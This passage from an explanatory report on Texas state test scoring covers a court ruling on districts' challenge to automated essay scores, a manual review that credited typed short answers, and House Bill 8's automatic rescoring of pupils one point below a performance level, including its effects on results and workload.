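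The court did not find that the scores were accurate. The commissioner is immune from such lawsuits unless he breaks the law, and Texas law doesn't say whether people or machines should score the tests. The law leaves reliability to an independent body, and the court accepted that the advisory committee was independent and had approved the tests. A partly dissenting opinion would have let the districts obtain some of the agency's data before the court decided whether the case could go ahead. The majority thought the districts were asking for far too much. The districts' request included data on rescoring and essay scores, which might have shown whether the machine was to blame.

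### Typed words that the engine did not score

Some score corrections in Texas don't involve the automated essay scorer. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 pupils had gained credit for short typed entries, such as a number, a word or a phrase. The agency's staff had reviewed more than 1.6 million reading tests for answers that deserved credit but didn't fit the original marking rules. For example, they might accept "ferst" for "first". An agency spokesperson said that the automated scoring engine had graded none of these answers.

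The review raised the scores of about 1.7% of the tests, and five districts and nine schools received better ratings. These results don't measure how well the engine scores essays. The review helped about twice as many pupils as the districts' requests did that year, and no district had to choose the tests or risk a fee.

### Rescoring pupils one point below the next level

Texas has since added a trigger based on closeness to a pass mark. House Bill 8, passed in September 2025, replaces STAAR with a new test from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the agency must automatically rescore a pupil's written answers if one more point would lift the pupil to the next performance level in reading. Schools pay nothing for this and can still request other rescoring. The agency's notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One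 Point from the Next Performance Level* announced that human rescoring would start early, with essays from the December 2025 high-school tests.

Rescoring delayed some of the December results. The Texas Education Agency (2026) gave districts their first data on 15 January, but scores were incomplete for pupils whose essays it was rescoring. The complete file was due on 23 January. Districts also received a one-off comparison of those pupils' old and new essay scores. Statewide totals do not appear to be public, so it is unknown how many scores the rescoring changed.

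The new trigger has a clear advantage over low confidence because it can catch errors the machine made with high confidence. But it covers only pupils just below a level. Suppose 1,000 pupils are one point short of a level and another 1,000 have just reached it. Suppose also that a fresh reading would raise a fifth of the essays in each group by a point and lower another fifth by a point. Rescoring the first group moves 200 pupils up a level. The second group isn't rescored, so 200 pupils who would have dropped a level keep theirs.

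There is a good case for treating the two groups differently if wrongly failing a pupil does more harm than wrongly passing one. But the share of pupils who reach each level will rise even if teaching and scoring stay the same, so anyone comparing results from before and after the change needs to allow for that.

The trigger will also miss many of the largest errors. A pupil whose essay wrongly loses four points gets an automatic rescore only if the total is one point below a level. If the total is two or three points below, nobody rereads the essay unless another trigger selects it or somebody requests a rescore. Many of the Dallas third graders who gained four points or more might still have needed their district to request one.

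The trigger could select many essays. The tests have four performance levels and therefore three boundaries. If 2% of pupils were one point short of each boundary, the trigger would select 6% of the 3.2 million reading tests, or about 192,000, which is three times the number of requests in spring 2026.

Readers will also have less time. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Overview of House Bill 8* (2025), schools must have results within two business days after the testing period closes. Pupils will write their essays in April and take the rest of the reading test in May, which leaves several weeks for the first scoring. But the agency can't tell who is one point short of a boundary until it has the May answers. For pupils who take the test on the last day, it will have two business days to find the borderline cases, get their essays rescored and report the results. It could avoid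 the rush by having people read more of the essays in April, but many of those readings would be unnecessary.
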